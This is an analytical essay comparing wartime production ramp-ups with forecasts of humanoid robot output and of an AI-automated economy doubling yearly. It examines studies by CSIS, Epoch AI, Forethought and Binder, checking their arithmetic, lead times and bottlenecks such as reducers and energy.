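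### How long major weapons would take to replace

Cancian and colleagues' study, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked how long American industry would need to replace the armed forces' whole stock of each major weapon. It took production rates from Pentagon budget documents and calculated

T = L + (I − L × R) / S

where T is the time in years, I the number of weapons the armed forces want to own, R the yearly output on one eight-hour shift five days a week, S the maximum yearly output with existing facilities, and L the lead time before output can rise. The Apache helicopter had a stock of 639, a normal rate of 98 a year, a maximum of 144 and a lead time of one year. Replacing the stock would take 1 + (639 − 98)/144, or about 4.8 years, compared with 6.5 at the normal rate.

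For the 38 major programmes with usable data, the average was 8.4 years at the maximum rate and 13.8 at the normal one. Adding two shifts could in theory triple output, but many plants would run out of equipment or space long before that. Wheeled vehicles, which resemble civilian trucks, took 3.3 years on average, against 5.6 for other programmes. The study treated warships separately. Submarines took almost 20 years and aircraft carriers took 54.

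These estimates exclude new plants and converted civilian factories, so they are too long for a country that fully mobilises, which could build another shipyard in much less than 54 years. The estimates may be too short for a country that does not fully mobilise, because they use lead times from ordinary repeat orders, and a jump to maximum output would probably take longer.

American forces used up large numbers of missiles in a 39-day campaign against Iran in 2026. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* combined planned deliveries with published lead times to estimate when stocks would recover. Tomahawk cruise missile stocks would recover by late 2030 and THAAD interceptor stocks by the end of 2029. Stocks of the JASSM, another cruise missile, would recover within months to a year, because the Air Force had been buying nearly 500 a year for a decade. A new JASSM order would still take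 about six months to put under contract, 36 more to produce the first missile and another 11 to finish. CSIS concluded that the problem is now time rather than money.

### Slow plants or weak priority

No Western government mobilised its economy for Ukraine. None stopped car production or rationed metal, as the United States did in the Second World War. The Polish magazine Altair puts American investment in the shell expansion at $4.5 billion, less than 0.02 per cent of annual GDP. The shell record may therefore not show how fast industry can grow under extreme priority.

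Russia's output supports this objection. United24 Media reported Kubilius as saying that Russia made four million artillery shells in 2025 and the EU two million, although the EU's economy is several times larger. The comparison is imperfect, because Russia inherited Soviet ammunition plants and the two totals may cover different calibres. Even so, Europe was probably not near a physical limit.

Some delays would have remained under any priority, so the useful question is which ones.

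| Cause of delay | Example | Likely effect of top priority |
|---|---|---|
| Late orders | The Army signed a $635 million contract for a new artillery complex in Iowa two months before the October 2025 deadline | Would remove most of the delay |
| Competition for materials | An Army spokesman blamed supply chains and raw materials for the delay in 2025 | Would remove much of it, at the expense of other products |
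| Machines that don't work | Mesquite | Could pay for proven machines as well, but not make the adapted ones work |
| Parts that nobody makes any more | Stinger's seeker | Would save little, since engineers still have to redesign and test them |

On this reading, the shell case is poor evidence of the highest possible growth rate, but Mesquite and the Stinger are good evidence about lead times because both were funded early. The case also matters for forecasts that assume wartime urgency without saying who would supply it. Western leaders called shells urgent from 2022, yet France took more than four and a half years to order its larger plant.

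## Forecasting robot production from past ramp-ups

No government has yet given robots first claim on money and materials, so forecasts of how fast robot production would grow under such a priority have to rely on evidence from products that had one. Denain and Rivière's Epoch AI study, published in April 2026, is the most detailed attempt. They imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work and that demand becomes nearly unlimited, while ordinary engineers, managers and workers still run the factories. They mostly leave out robots that build more robots.

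### Six shocks and one growth factor

The forecast applies a range of speed-ups from past shocks to the current growth rates of robots. The first two columns of figures below come from the forecast, and the last is the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

| Case | Annual multiplier before | Annual multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
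| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range covers the fighters, the shells and both sets of tanks, but not rubber or drones.

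To apply the factor, a forecaster multiplies a robot's present annual growth by it and puts the result into the doubling-time formula used earlier for aircraft:

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln(f × g)

where g is the present annual multiplier and f is the acceleration factor. Quadrupeds, the four-legged robots that inspect and guard industrial sites, double in output every 10 months, so g is 2^(12/10), or 2.3. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 3.2 and a doubling time of 7.1 months. Multiplying by 2.2 gives 5.1 and a doubling time of 5.1 months. Denain and Rivière give a slightly wider range of 5 to 8 months. The table applies the same formula to all five types of robot they study. For humanoids it uses the slower growth that they assume by the end of 2027, because they distrust the present doubling time of six months.

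| Robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time without a shock | With a factor of 1.4 | With a factor of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 9 months (assumed) | 7 months | 5 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 16 months | 8 months |
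| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 20 months | 10 months |

Denain and Rivière then suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years at the faster growth rates would bring output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

### How much the answer depends on the choices

Including the two omitted cases would widen the range for quadrupeds to between 3.5 and 8 months. Omitting rubber is reasonable for robots with an established industry, since the rubber multiplier is measured from almost no production. Omitting it is harder to defend for humanoids, because a humanoid that could do a factory worker's job would be close to a new product, and production of a new product can grow very fast at first.

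The table's drone row doesn't seem to measure attack drone production. If attack drone output had grown only 1.32-fold a year for three years to reach two million a year, it would have started at nearly 900,000 a year, far more than a few workshops could build. Attack drone production must have grown much faster than the table suggests. The 1.32 figure is close to the growth rate for drones of all kinds, which double every 33 months, or grow 1.29-fold a year.

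More basically, a ratio of multipliers may not carry over from one product to another. Multiplying by 1.4 to 2.2 assumes that a shock adds between half a doubling and slightly more than one doubling a year, however fast production was already growing. Of the six cases, only American tank production was growing quickly before its shock, and that earlier growth rate is a doubtful baseline because it presumably reflected rearmament already under way. So there is hardly any precedent for accelerating production that already more than doubles every year, as it does for quadrupeds and humanoids.

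Another method is to look only at how fast products grew once the emergency had begun. The median annual multiplier after the shock is about 2.4, roughly the current rate for quadrupeds, so by this method a shock might barely speed them up. To reach the top of the humanoid range, output would have to multiply by 5.5 a year for three years, faster than in any of the six cases. Production of American heavy bombers grew almost that fast between 1940 and 1943, but it started from 61 aircraft. A shock would probably still help, because it would bring in money that robot makers do not have today, but the upper half of the range looks too high.

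The forecast depends even more on the assumed growth before the shock than on the historical cases. If humanoid output were doubling every 12 months in 2027 instead of every nine, the same calculation would give 4 to 17 million a year in 2030. If it were still doubling every six months, the result would be 35 to 136 million. Baselines can also shift quickly. China's output of industrial robots rose 32.3 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, according to official figures reported by 王 (2026) in *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%*. At that rate, output doubles in about 30 months, compared with the 98 months that Denain and Rivière found for robotic arms worldwide, although the Chinese category may be broader and China may be taking sales from other countries.

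### Counting factories and reducers

The same study also works from the bottom up, by asking what factories and parts a given output would need.

Denain and Rivière base their floor-space estimate on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant belonging to the American robot maker Agility, which has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. If it reached 60 per cent of that target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car plant. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would need 110 million square feet, or about twenty of Tesla's largest plants. But RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, and at that rate the same output would need more than a billion square feet.

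They estimate that those plants would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, based on battery and car factories. Scaling RoboFab's planned staff of 500 to the same output gives about 800,000, roughly seven times the top of that range. A larger plant should need fewer people per robot, but scale alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Even 800,000 is fewer than the American airframe industry employed in 1943, so labour would probably not stop a determined government.

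Parts are a tighter limit, especially reducers, the compact gear sets between a motor and a joint. A reducer trades the motor's speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers. The table shows how many humanoids a year the world's present output of each part could supply if no other industry used that part.

| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads, such as thighs | 500,000 |
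| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for tight spaces such as wrists | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Precise position sensors (encoders) | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

The limit of 500,000 humanoids a year comes from dividing world output of reducers by the number each robot needs. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six. They make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, and a humanoid needs four.

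The strain wave figure may be too high. It assumes world output of 12 million reducers a year, but robots made in China, the largest market for industrial robots, used only 1.4 million in 2025, according to a brokerage report summarised in 中财网's *人形机器人量产加速 绿的谐波龙头优势全面爆发* (2026). Other machines may use many of the rest. If world output were 3 million, strain wave reducers would limit humanoid production more than any other input, to about 250,000 a year.

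Reducers did not yet limit robot production in 2025. The Chinese firm Leaderdrive sold 425,000 strain wave reducers that year, 72.5 per cent more than the year before, and still used only 68 per cent of its capacity. A brokerage expects Chinese robots to need 20.7 million such reducers by 2030, nearly fifteen times as many as in 2025. However, brokers recommending a share have reason to be optimistic.

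Denain and Rivière think reducer output could rise fourfold by 2030 under existing plans, and 10 to 30 times after a shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They point out that reducers need tolerances of micrometres but no clean rooms, and that Chinese makers are investing heavily close to their customers. Wartime ramp-ups give reason for more caution. American machine tool output, probably the closest wartime parallel, rose about sevenfold in three years, and aluminium capacity rose nearly eightfold in four. A tenfold rise in three years would be slightly faster than both, and a thirtyfold rise would be far larger than either.

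Production methods would also have to change. *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫* (张, 2026) quotes an executive at Schaeffler, a German parts maker, who said that firms usually machine one type of robot reducer, which is slow in large volumes, and that Schaeffler had switched to stamping. The executive also said that assembling a single joint still takes dozens of bolts. Some suppliers are expanding very fast anyway. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that EYOU, a Shanghai joint maker, sold 95,000 complete joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026. The 2026 figure is the company's own forecast, but even half of it would be a fivefold increase.

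The design of the hand could change all of these figures. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) per hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. That would cut the total from 5–15 million robots to 2–5 million. But warehouses and light factories may not need such hands, and better software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

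| Output a year by the end of 2030 | From past shocks | Clearly achievable from the bottom up | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | Above 20 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Denain and Rivière attribute the lower bottom-up figures partly to plant construction, which would take up much of 2028. But wartime firms had to build plants too, so the historical multipliers probably already include some of that delay. The reducers are a more important difference between humanoids and wartime products. The bottom-up range is the more believable one, and its lower part is the safer estimate.

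### A billion robots from car plants

Todd reaches a much larger number from the total mass of cars produced each year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms, which is equivalent to 1.7 billion robots at 80 kilograms each. Todd assumes that half of this capacity would carry over to robots, which leaves about 840 million a year, and rounds this to a billion. There could be enough demand for them, since Todd estimates that a mass-produced humanoid would eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run.

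Weight is a poor guide to how many robots a plant can make. Todd's calculation implies that a car plant could build about nine robots in place of each car. Denain and Rivière's densities imply roughly one, because a square foot of factory makes about as many humanoids as cars. At that rate, the world's car plants could make about 80 million robots a year. A finished robot is small, but workers or machines still have to fit and test dozens of joints, and Todd agrees that this extra processing might halve the nine-to-one estimate.

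The calculation also doesn't estimate how long the ramp-up would take. Todd based the guess of under five years on the wartime conversion of car plants, and *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to make it more precise in a reply. Kokotajlo thought that combat aircraft output had grown about tenfold in one or two years early in the war and then roughly doubled each year. Kokotajlo inferred that humanoid output might grow about tenfold a year for a couple of years, and suggested that it could go from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

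Those numbers are inconsistent. Going from 10,000 to a billion takes five tenfold years in a row. Two tenfold years followed by three doublings would give 8 million, which is close to the middle of Denain and Rivière's bottom-up estimate. The war is not a precedent for even two tenfold years, because neither aircraft output overall nor heavy bomber output grew tenfold in any year. Todd conceded that ten times a year for five years sounded like a lot and that the wartime economy had not quite managed it. This understates the gap, since heavy bomber output grew 263-fold in four years and the forecast needs 100,000-fold growth in five.

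Other objections concern parts and materials. A billion humanoids would need 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes, and car plants don't make them. A commenter on Todd's post argues that materials and parts limit large factories far more often than buildings do, and that complex precision robots could take twenty years to go from laboratory to mass production. In response to similar doubts, Kokotajlo said that cars and robots share most of their basic components, such as motors, batteries and sensors, and that robots don't need the giant presses that cars do. The kinds of component do overlap, but that doesn't show that industry could make enough of them.

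The objection about lithium is weaker. Todd mentions a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's present lithium production. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, so ten times that would give each robot a 20 kilowatt-hour battery, which would last almost three days at the 0.3 kilowatts that Todd gives for Tesla's robot. A battery for an eight-hour shift would hold 2.4 kilowatt-hours, and a billion of them would need about 1.2 times present battery output. That is still an enormous amount, but carmakers could free a good part of it by stopping production of electric cars.

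People would also still want cars, and would pay more for them as plants switched to making robots. Todd replies that converting only half the plants would still give half a billion robots, which is fair for an estimate meant only to get the order of magnitude right. A government that banned car production, as the US did in 1942, could convert more plants.

If car plants prove unsuitable, Todd's alternative is much slower. Tesla has often more than doubled its car output within a year, and at one doubling a year, robot production would take 17 years to climb from 10,000 to a billion. Starting from the roughly 50,000 humanoids expected in 2026 would shorten that to 14. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make a scale-up two to ten times faster, but the wartime record can't be used to test a guess about AI.

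### How many humanoids factories make now

Counts of humanoid robot output differ between sources. For 2025, the research firm Omdia expected about 13,000 shipments (TechNode, 2026), while Denain and Rivière estimate that 16,000 were made. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counts just over 22,000 and expects more than 50,000 for the year. The market researcher IDC counts nearly 25,000 for the same six months, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). TechNode (2026) reports another count of 19,100, with 60,000 projected for the year.

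Chinese officials give higher figures. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and warns that this figure can't be compared with the 14,400 reported for 2025. Zhang's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026) reports that an industry ministry official said production had passed 40,000 "by the end of June" and would exceed 100,000 in 2026.

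The 40,000 may be a running total for all years. Counterpoint puts the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, at about 17,000 in the first half, and the top five at 86 per cent of the market. On these figures, other makers could not have built another 23,000. The 14,400 robots of 2025, about 20,000 Chinese robots in early 2026 and a few thousand from earlier years add up to nearly 40,000. The makers' own totals are consistent with this. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) covers Unitree's output up to August, and Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives 20,000 for AgiBot up to September. An estimate of 50,000 to 60,000 for 2026 therefore looks safer than 100,000.

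Growth from 16,000 to that level implies a doubling time of six to seven months, slightly slower than the earlier trend. Even a nine-month doubling time would be fast enough to reach the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027. But most of these robots do little productive work. Counterpoint found that more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, while manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehousing 5 per cent. Buyers in entertainment, research and data collection may not keep doubling their orders. IDC expects over 750,000 humanoids in 2030, up from the 510,000 it forecast in April in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Even the higher figure implies that growth will slow to about one doubling a year.

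Tesla is already testing the idea of converting car factories to make robots at its plant in Fremont, California, where it stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May 2026 and gave the space to its humanoid robot, Optimus. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that output rose from a few dozen a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August. Most of these robots stay inside Tesla for testing and training, so shipment counts may miss them.

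By October Tesla had installed most of a line designed to build a million robots a year, in space that had never produced cars at close to that rate. If the line reaches a million robots a year, it will support Todd's assumption that the factory capacity needed to build one car can build several robots. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said reaching that rate would take at least a year because parts of the design were still changing (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The hands wear out, the custom gears are not yet reliable, and suppliers have struggled to maintain quality as volume rises. In December EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* gave the end of 2027 as the target for large-scale production.

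On that schedule, Tesla will have taken about three months to get hundreds of robots a week from a converted car line, and at least seventeen months to reach large-scale production. Ford likewise had the building at Willow Run ready long before the design stopped changing. Tesla already has the floor space and most of the machines, so extra money would do little to speed up this line until its engineers have a robot hand that lasts.

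## Judging claims that automated industry could double every year

Forecasts of robot production concern a single product, which human engineers make with parts from other industries. The claim that automated industry could double every year also covers those other industries, including the mines, power stations and machine tool makers that robot production depends on. Several recent calculations of how fast machines could make more machines give roughly that rate, assuming that AI and robots can already do nearly all the work of production.

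### Capital, payback and factories that copy themselves

Forethought's note, written by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts from how long a factory takes to produce goods worth as much as itself:

T = K / V

where K is the value of its buildings and machines and V is the value it adds in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022 the note gives V as $2.6 billion and K as $5.4 billion. Both figures should be in trillions. All private plant and equipment in the United States is worth about $27 trillion, and manufacturers must own more than a five-thousandth of it. The ratio is the same either way, about two years. (The note also prints the formula upside down but does the arithmetic correctly.)

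Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the two years to one or less, mainly because they think superhuman AI management could cut the time by a factor of two to four. They base that factor on evidence that the best manual workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But some firms are more productive because they have newer machines, which AI managers could not copy immediately. The calculation also leaves out the capital that the factory's suppliers need. Manufacturers need about $2 of capital for each dollar of value they add in a year, while power companies need more than $7 for each dollar of electricity they sell.

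In their second method, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years, because a fast-growing robot maker would have to build factories instead of renting space in existing ones. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. Binder estimates six weeks, mostly by assuming a $30,000 robot.

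Payback periods are better evidence of investors' demand for robots than of how fast robots could be made. They also assume today's wages, and the price of manual work would fall as robots became more common.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start from construction times instead. They estimate that power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, ignoring permit delays. In their example, automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and the owners use three-quarters of their factories to do so. The stock therefore grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles in about two and a half. If building the new factories took thirty-one months, the average time for a wartime aircraft plant to reach full operation, the stock would double in a little over three years. They think growth could be much faster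 than in their example, since they also estimate that a robot would pay for itself within six months.

### An economy that builds itself

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) is more thorough because it follows the whole supply chain. It uses American government tables that divide the economy into 398 industries and record what each buys from the others, what equipment it owns and how fast that equipment wears out. The basic equation is

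x = A·x + D·x + B·(dx/dt)

where x lists the yearly output of every industry, A·x is the material that production uses up, D·x replaces worn-out equipment, and B·(dx/dt) is the new equipment needed for output to grow. Nothing goes to consumers. The fastest steady growth comes from finding the mix of industries that can all expand together at the highest possible rate, g.

With only one industry, the equation reduces to g = (1 − a − d) / b. If each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials (a) and 10 cents of replacement parts (d), 40 cents is left over. If it takes 50 cents of equipment (b) to produce a dollar of output a year, that 40 cents is enough to buy equipment for another 80 cents of annual output, so g is 0.8 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about ten months.

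Binder adds the costs of automation, mining, construction delays and human consumption one at a time. "Round the clock" below means running plants as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate, round the clock | Doubling time, round the clock | Doubling time, today's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 14 months |
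| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months | 15 months |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 16 months |
| Plus construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 18 months |
| Plus consumption by people | 0.32 | 26 months | 36 months |

The cost of robots hardly affects the doubling time, but allowing for consumption makes it nearly twice as long. The consumption row depends on assumptions about how patient people are, and Binder thinks competition between countries and firms would push reinvestment higher. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Doubling every year assumes that people get almost nothing extra while the economy grows.

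### How long new capital waits before it produces

These calculations describe what machines could do in theory. Forecasters cite the wartime record to argue that industry could be built that fast in practice. Their argument holds only if several things are true. Builders must be able to finish plants and bring them to full rate within months. Past ramp-ups must have been slow mostly because they lacked skill, management and coordination, and AI must be able to supply these. The remaining physical delays must be short. The cycle must also repeat, with each generation of factories building the next.

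Construction time is the easiest of these to test. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats a delay as money tied up while the economy grows. If all capital waits L years before it produces anything, the method reduces to

g = G × e^(−gL)

where G is the growth rate without delays. Binder counts a plant's average wait as about half its construction time, because builders buy the materials gradually. The table uses his G of 0.70, which includes the costs of robots, mining and energy.

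| Average wait | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 3 months | 14 months |
| 6 months | 16 months |
| 12 months | 19 months |
| 24 months | 24 months |

The average new aircraft plant of the Second World War took eighteen months to produce its first acceptable plane and another thirteen to reach full operation. If spending is spread evenly over the first eighteen months, the average delay between spending and the first plane is nine months. The gradual climb to full operation adds the equivalent of six or seven more. A total delay of fifteen or sixteen months gives a doubling time of about twenty months.

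Slow construction can't by itself rule out very fast growth. Even if every factory took as long to build as a wartime aircraft plant, Binder's economy would double in under two years. But slow construction does rule out doubling every year with today's methods and ordinary round-the-clock operation, because that would require almost no construction delay. If every machine ran every hour of the year, without stopping even for maintenance, the economy could still double annually with a construction delay of about nine months.

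The wait for new capacity may also be longer across the whole economy than it was for wartime plants, since mines and power stations take longer to build than assembly plants. In an economy that doubles every 14 months, half of all capacity is less than 14 months old, and the average wartime aircraft plant had not yet delivered a plane at that age.

### Which delays more skill would remove

Much of the wartime record suggests that skill and management were scarce. Aircraft companies needed time to enlarge their management teams, and Ford lost months to contradictory drawings.

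Other evidence suggests physical limits, such as Landon-Lane and Rockoff's conclusion that factories took time to build. Wartime speed also depended on things that managerial skill can't provide. In RUSI's *Creating Destruction*, a podcast from a British defence think tank, the historian Mark Wilson explains that business leaders relied on government, the military and their workforce. The government could stop car production, accept the risk that plants would sit idle and give one product priority for copper. Even a highly skilled AI manager would need a government or a very rich owner to do the same.

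The history of factories can't show whether AI can supply the missing skill. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current AI systems were not close to doing everything a skilled employee can do, but expects that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery.

Forethought describes an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms and two from office staff taking manual jobs. This looks much too high for the first few years. Better instructions would reduce waste, but ten times the output would still need several times the steel and electricity, and even well-directed workers would first have to build the mills and power stations.

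The stages of a ramp-up differ a good deal in how much extra skill would help.

| Stage | Would more skilled labour shorten it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Funding the plant | Hardly | Someone must accept the loss if demand disappears, as aircraft makers would not in 1940 |
| Sharing out materials | Partly | Better tracking would stop hoarding but would not add copper |
| Freezing the design | Greatly | Users still discover new needs, as bomber crews did |
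| Making the tools | Partly | Machines still have to cut and harden metal, and the machines may be scarce |
| Putting up the building | Partly | Work that has to happen in sequence, and deliveries |
| Starting the process | Partly | Calculation might predict an effect like Hanford's xenon, but someone has to run the equipment to find dirt in the oil |
| Holding quality | Greatly for faults that show at once | Faults that take months of storage or use to appear |
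| Raising the rate | Greatly | The speed of the machines |
| Clearing the slowest input | Finding it, yes | Building the mine, smelter or power station |

Most of the stages that skill can't shorten are brief when a new factory copies one that already works. Human crews built Tesla's Shanghai plant in about ten months according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, or eight according to Denain and Rivière. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives six months, apparently because it counts the 168 working days as calendar days, and suggests that robot crews could build in three to six months. A ten-month build followed by a short climb to full output means an average wait of perhaps six months, or a doubling time of about 16 months. A factory with a new process would take longer, and nobody has shown that power stations or mines can be built as fast as car plants.

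### One product against the whole economy

Because so much wartime growth was reallocation, production records greatly overstate how fast total output can grow. In the official national accounts, real American GDP grew by about 90 per cent between 1939 and 1944, a doubling time of a little over five years. Growth peaked at about 19 per cent in 1942. By comparison, Binder's central rate of 0.59 means growth of 80 per cent a year.

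Even wartime growth came partly from hiring the unemployed, which could happen only once. About 17 per cent of American workers were unemployed in 1939, counting people on government relief work, and about 1 per cent in 1944. If the unemployed had produced as much as other workers, employing them would have raised output by about a fifth. The GDP figure is also uncertain, because most weapons had no market price.

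| American output or capacity | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe weight, 1940 to 1944 | 45-fold | 9 months |
| Aircraft plant floor space, 1940 to 1944 | About 12-fold | 13 months |
| Machine tools, 1939 to 1942 | About 7-fold | 13 months |
| Aluminium capacity, four years to 1943 | Nearly 8-fold | About 16 months |
| Steel and electricity, 1939 to 1944 | Less than 2-fold | Over 5 years |
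| GDP, 1939 to 1944 | About 1.9-fold | Over 5 years |

Aircraft makers used so little of the country's metal, power and labour in 1940 that they could multiply their output many times before other industries had to give up much. Steel mills and power stations already served the whole economy, so they had no larger industry to draw on. An automated economy that doubled every year would have to expand its mines, machine tool makers and power stations at the same rate, which the aircraft programme did not have to do.

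The comparison is partly unfair to Binder. The wartime economy could not manufacture workers, and most of its extra output was weapons, which produce nothing. An economy that made robots and machines instead should be able to grow faster than 19 per cent a year. It would also make machine tools and factory buildings, which doubled about every 13 months when they had wartime priority, close to Binder's central estimate of 14 months. But the industries that supplied their steel and power were growing far more slowly. The record contains no case in which all the industries that make capital goods doubled together at that pace, so it can't confirm the estimate. It only makes the rate believable for one industry at a time.

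### The first doubling

Binder does not expect today's economy to grow this fast from the start, because it produces the wrong mix of output. In the fastest-growing mix in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent now, and construction about 20 per cent, compared with 5. Binder warns that these shares are rough, since prices would change. Still, a sixteenfold rise in machinery output at the pace of wartime machine tools would take a little over four years, even if the economy as a whole did not grow.

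That is close to the result of Binder's own model of the transition, in which electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Electricity is the slowest of the essential industries because it is already large and needs so much capital. Anyone who cites Binder for a doubling every year should add that the first doubling takes about four years.

Converting existing plants would not bring the first doubling much closer. In the model, scrapping buildings and machines and reusing their parts speeds it up by at most a few months if consumption stays at its current level. Most existing capital is already making things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for making machines. The car industry was a huge source of capacity for tanks and aircraft engines in 1942, but it would add little to an effort to double everything. A government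 could also cut consumption, as wartime governments did, but postponing purchases of durable goods made almost no difference in the model.

Giving automated industry low priority would matter less than it did for artillery shells. In a simpler version of the calculation, a country that put 13 per cent of its GDP into automated industry would double its total output in about five years, and one that put in 0.1 per cent would take about twelve. The automated sector grows by reinvesting its own output, so a sector that starts smaller needs a few more doublings to reach the same size. This assumes that the sector can grow at its full rate while it is still tiny, which is doubtful, because a small group of factories can't make all its own machine tools and chips.

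Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised chips as a likely bottleneck. One argued that doubling output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more chip plants could make up for the long lead times. Binder also accepted that a chip shortage could be hidden inside one of the model's larger industries.

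The commenter's worry is the better supported of the two. In 1940 oleo struts were a trivial share of an aircraft's cost, but a shortage of them could still have stopped planes from leaving the factory. A table in dollars implies that a little more of something else could replace a missing part. Another commenter's distinction supports Binder's view, though, because only the most advanced chips need the equipment that is hardest to make, and production of simpler chips would be much easier to scale up.

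### Whether the doublings can continue

No wartime ramp-up tested whether industry can keep doubling year after year. Governments paid for one large round of factories, which made weapons until orders fell. For automated industry to double every year, each round of factories would have to produce the next, and after ten doublings output would be about a thousand times larger.

Metals look like a modest problem. Binder estimates that, as miners moved to poorer ore, mining a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much capital in an economy twice today's size and 3.3 times as much in one ten times today's size. For iron, the tenfold larger economy would need only 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. Together the metals would lower the growth rate by about 0.02.

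Energy matters much more. Building four times today's capital would use most of the remaining oil. Switching entirely to nuclear power would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.50, and switching to solar panels with four hours of battery storage would cut it to 0.45, even at the lower prices expected for 2030. Those rates give doubling times of about 17 and 18 months before any delays. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is optimistic.

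Some jobs may also be hard to automate. Binder answers that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people, because workers freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining ones. That growth would take a little over four years at one doubling a year. This assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining tasks and live near the work. Given the turnover in wartime aircraft plants, the shortage would probably come sooner, but still after several doublings.

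Demand might limit growth before labour does. One reader of Binder's work asked who would buy all the cars if output doubled every month. Others replied that growth doesn't depend on consumers, because states could compete in arms or their leaders could want to remake the world. The war supports both views, since a government bought far more planes than any market would have, but American aircraft output nearly stopped growing in 1944, when the armed forces had enough. Binder points out that giving everyone the living standard of a rich American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there could be buyers for three or four doublings if people could pay for the goods.

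Governments might also forbid the build-out. Binder thinks a permanent ban is unlikely because any country that allowed automated factories would soon be far richer than the others. This argument is persuasive over decades but weaker over the first few years, because a small country would need machine tools and chips from the few countries that make them, and those countries could refuse to sell.

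### Whether wartime speed is a floor

Some people who expect superintelligent AI think all these comparisons are too cautious. A commenter on Todd's post argues that if superintelligence were involved at every level, the lower bound should be perhaps five times the speed of human ramp-ups, and the upper bound should be nanotechnology that a superintelligence could develop almost at once. Denain and Rivière's forecast leaves out AI-run factories, so it can't settle the question.

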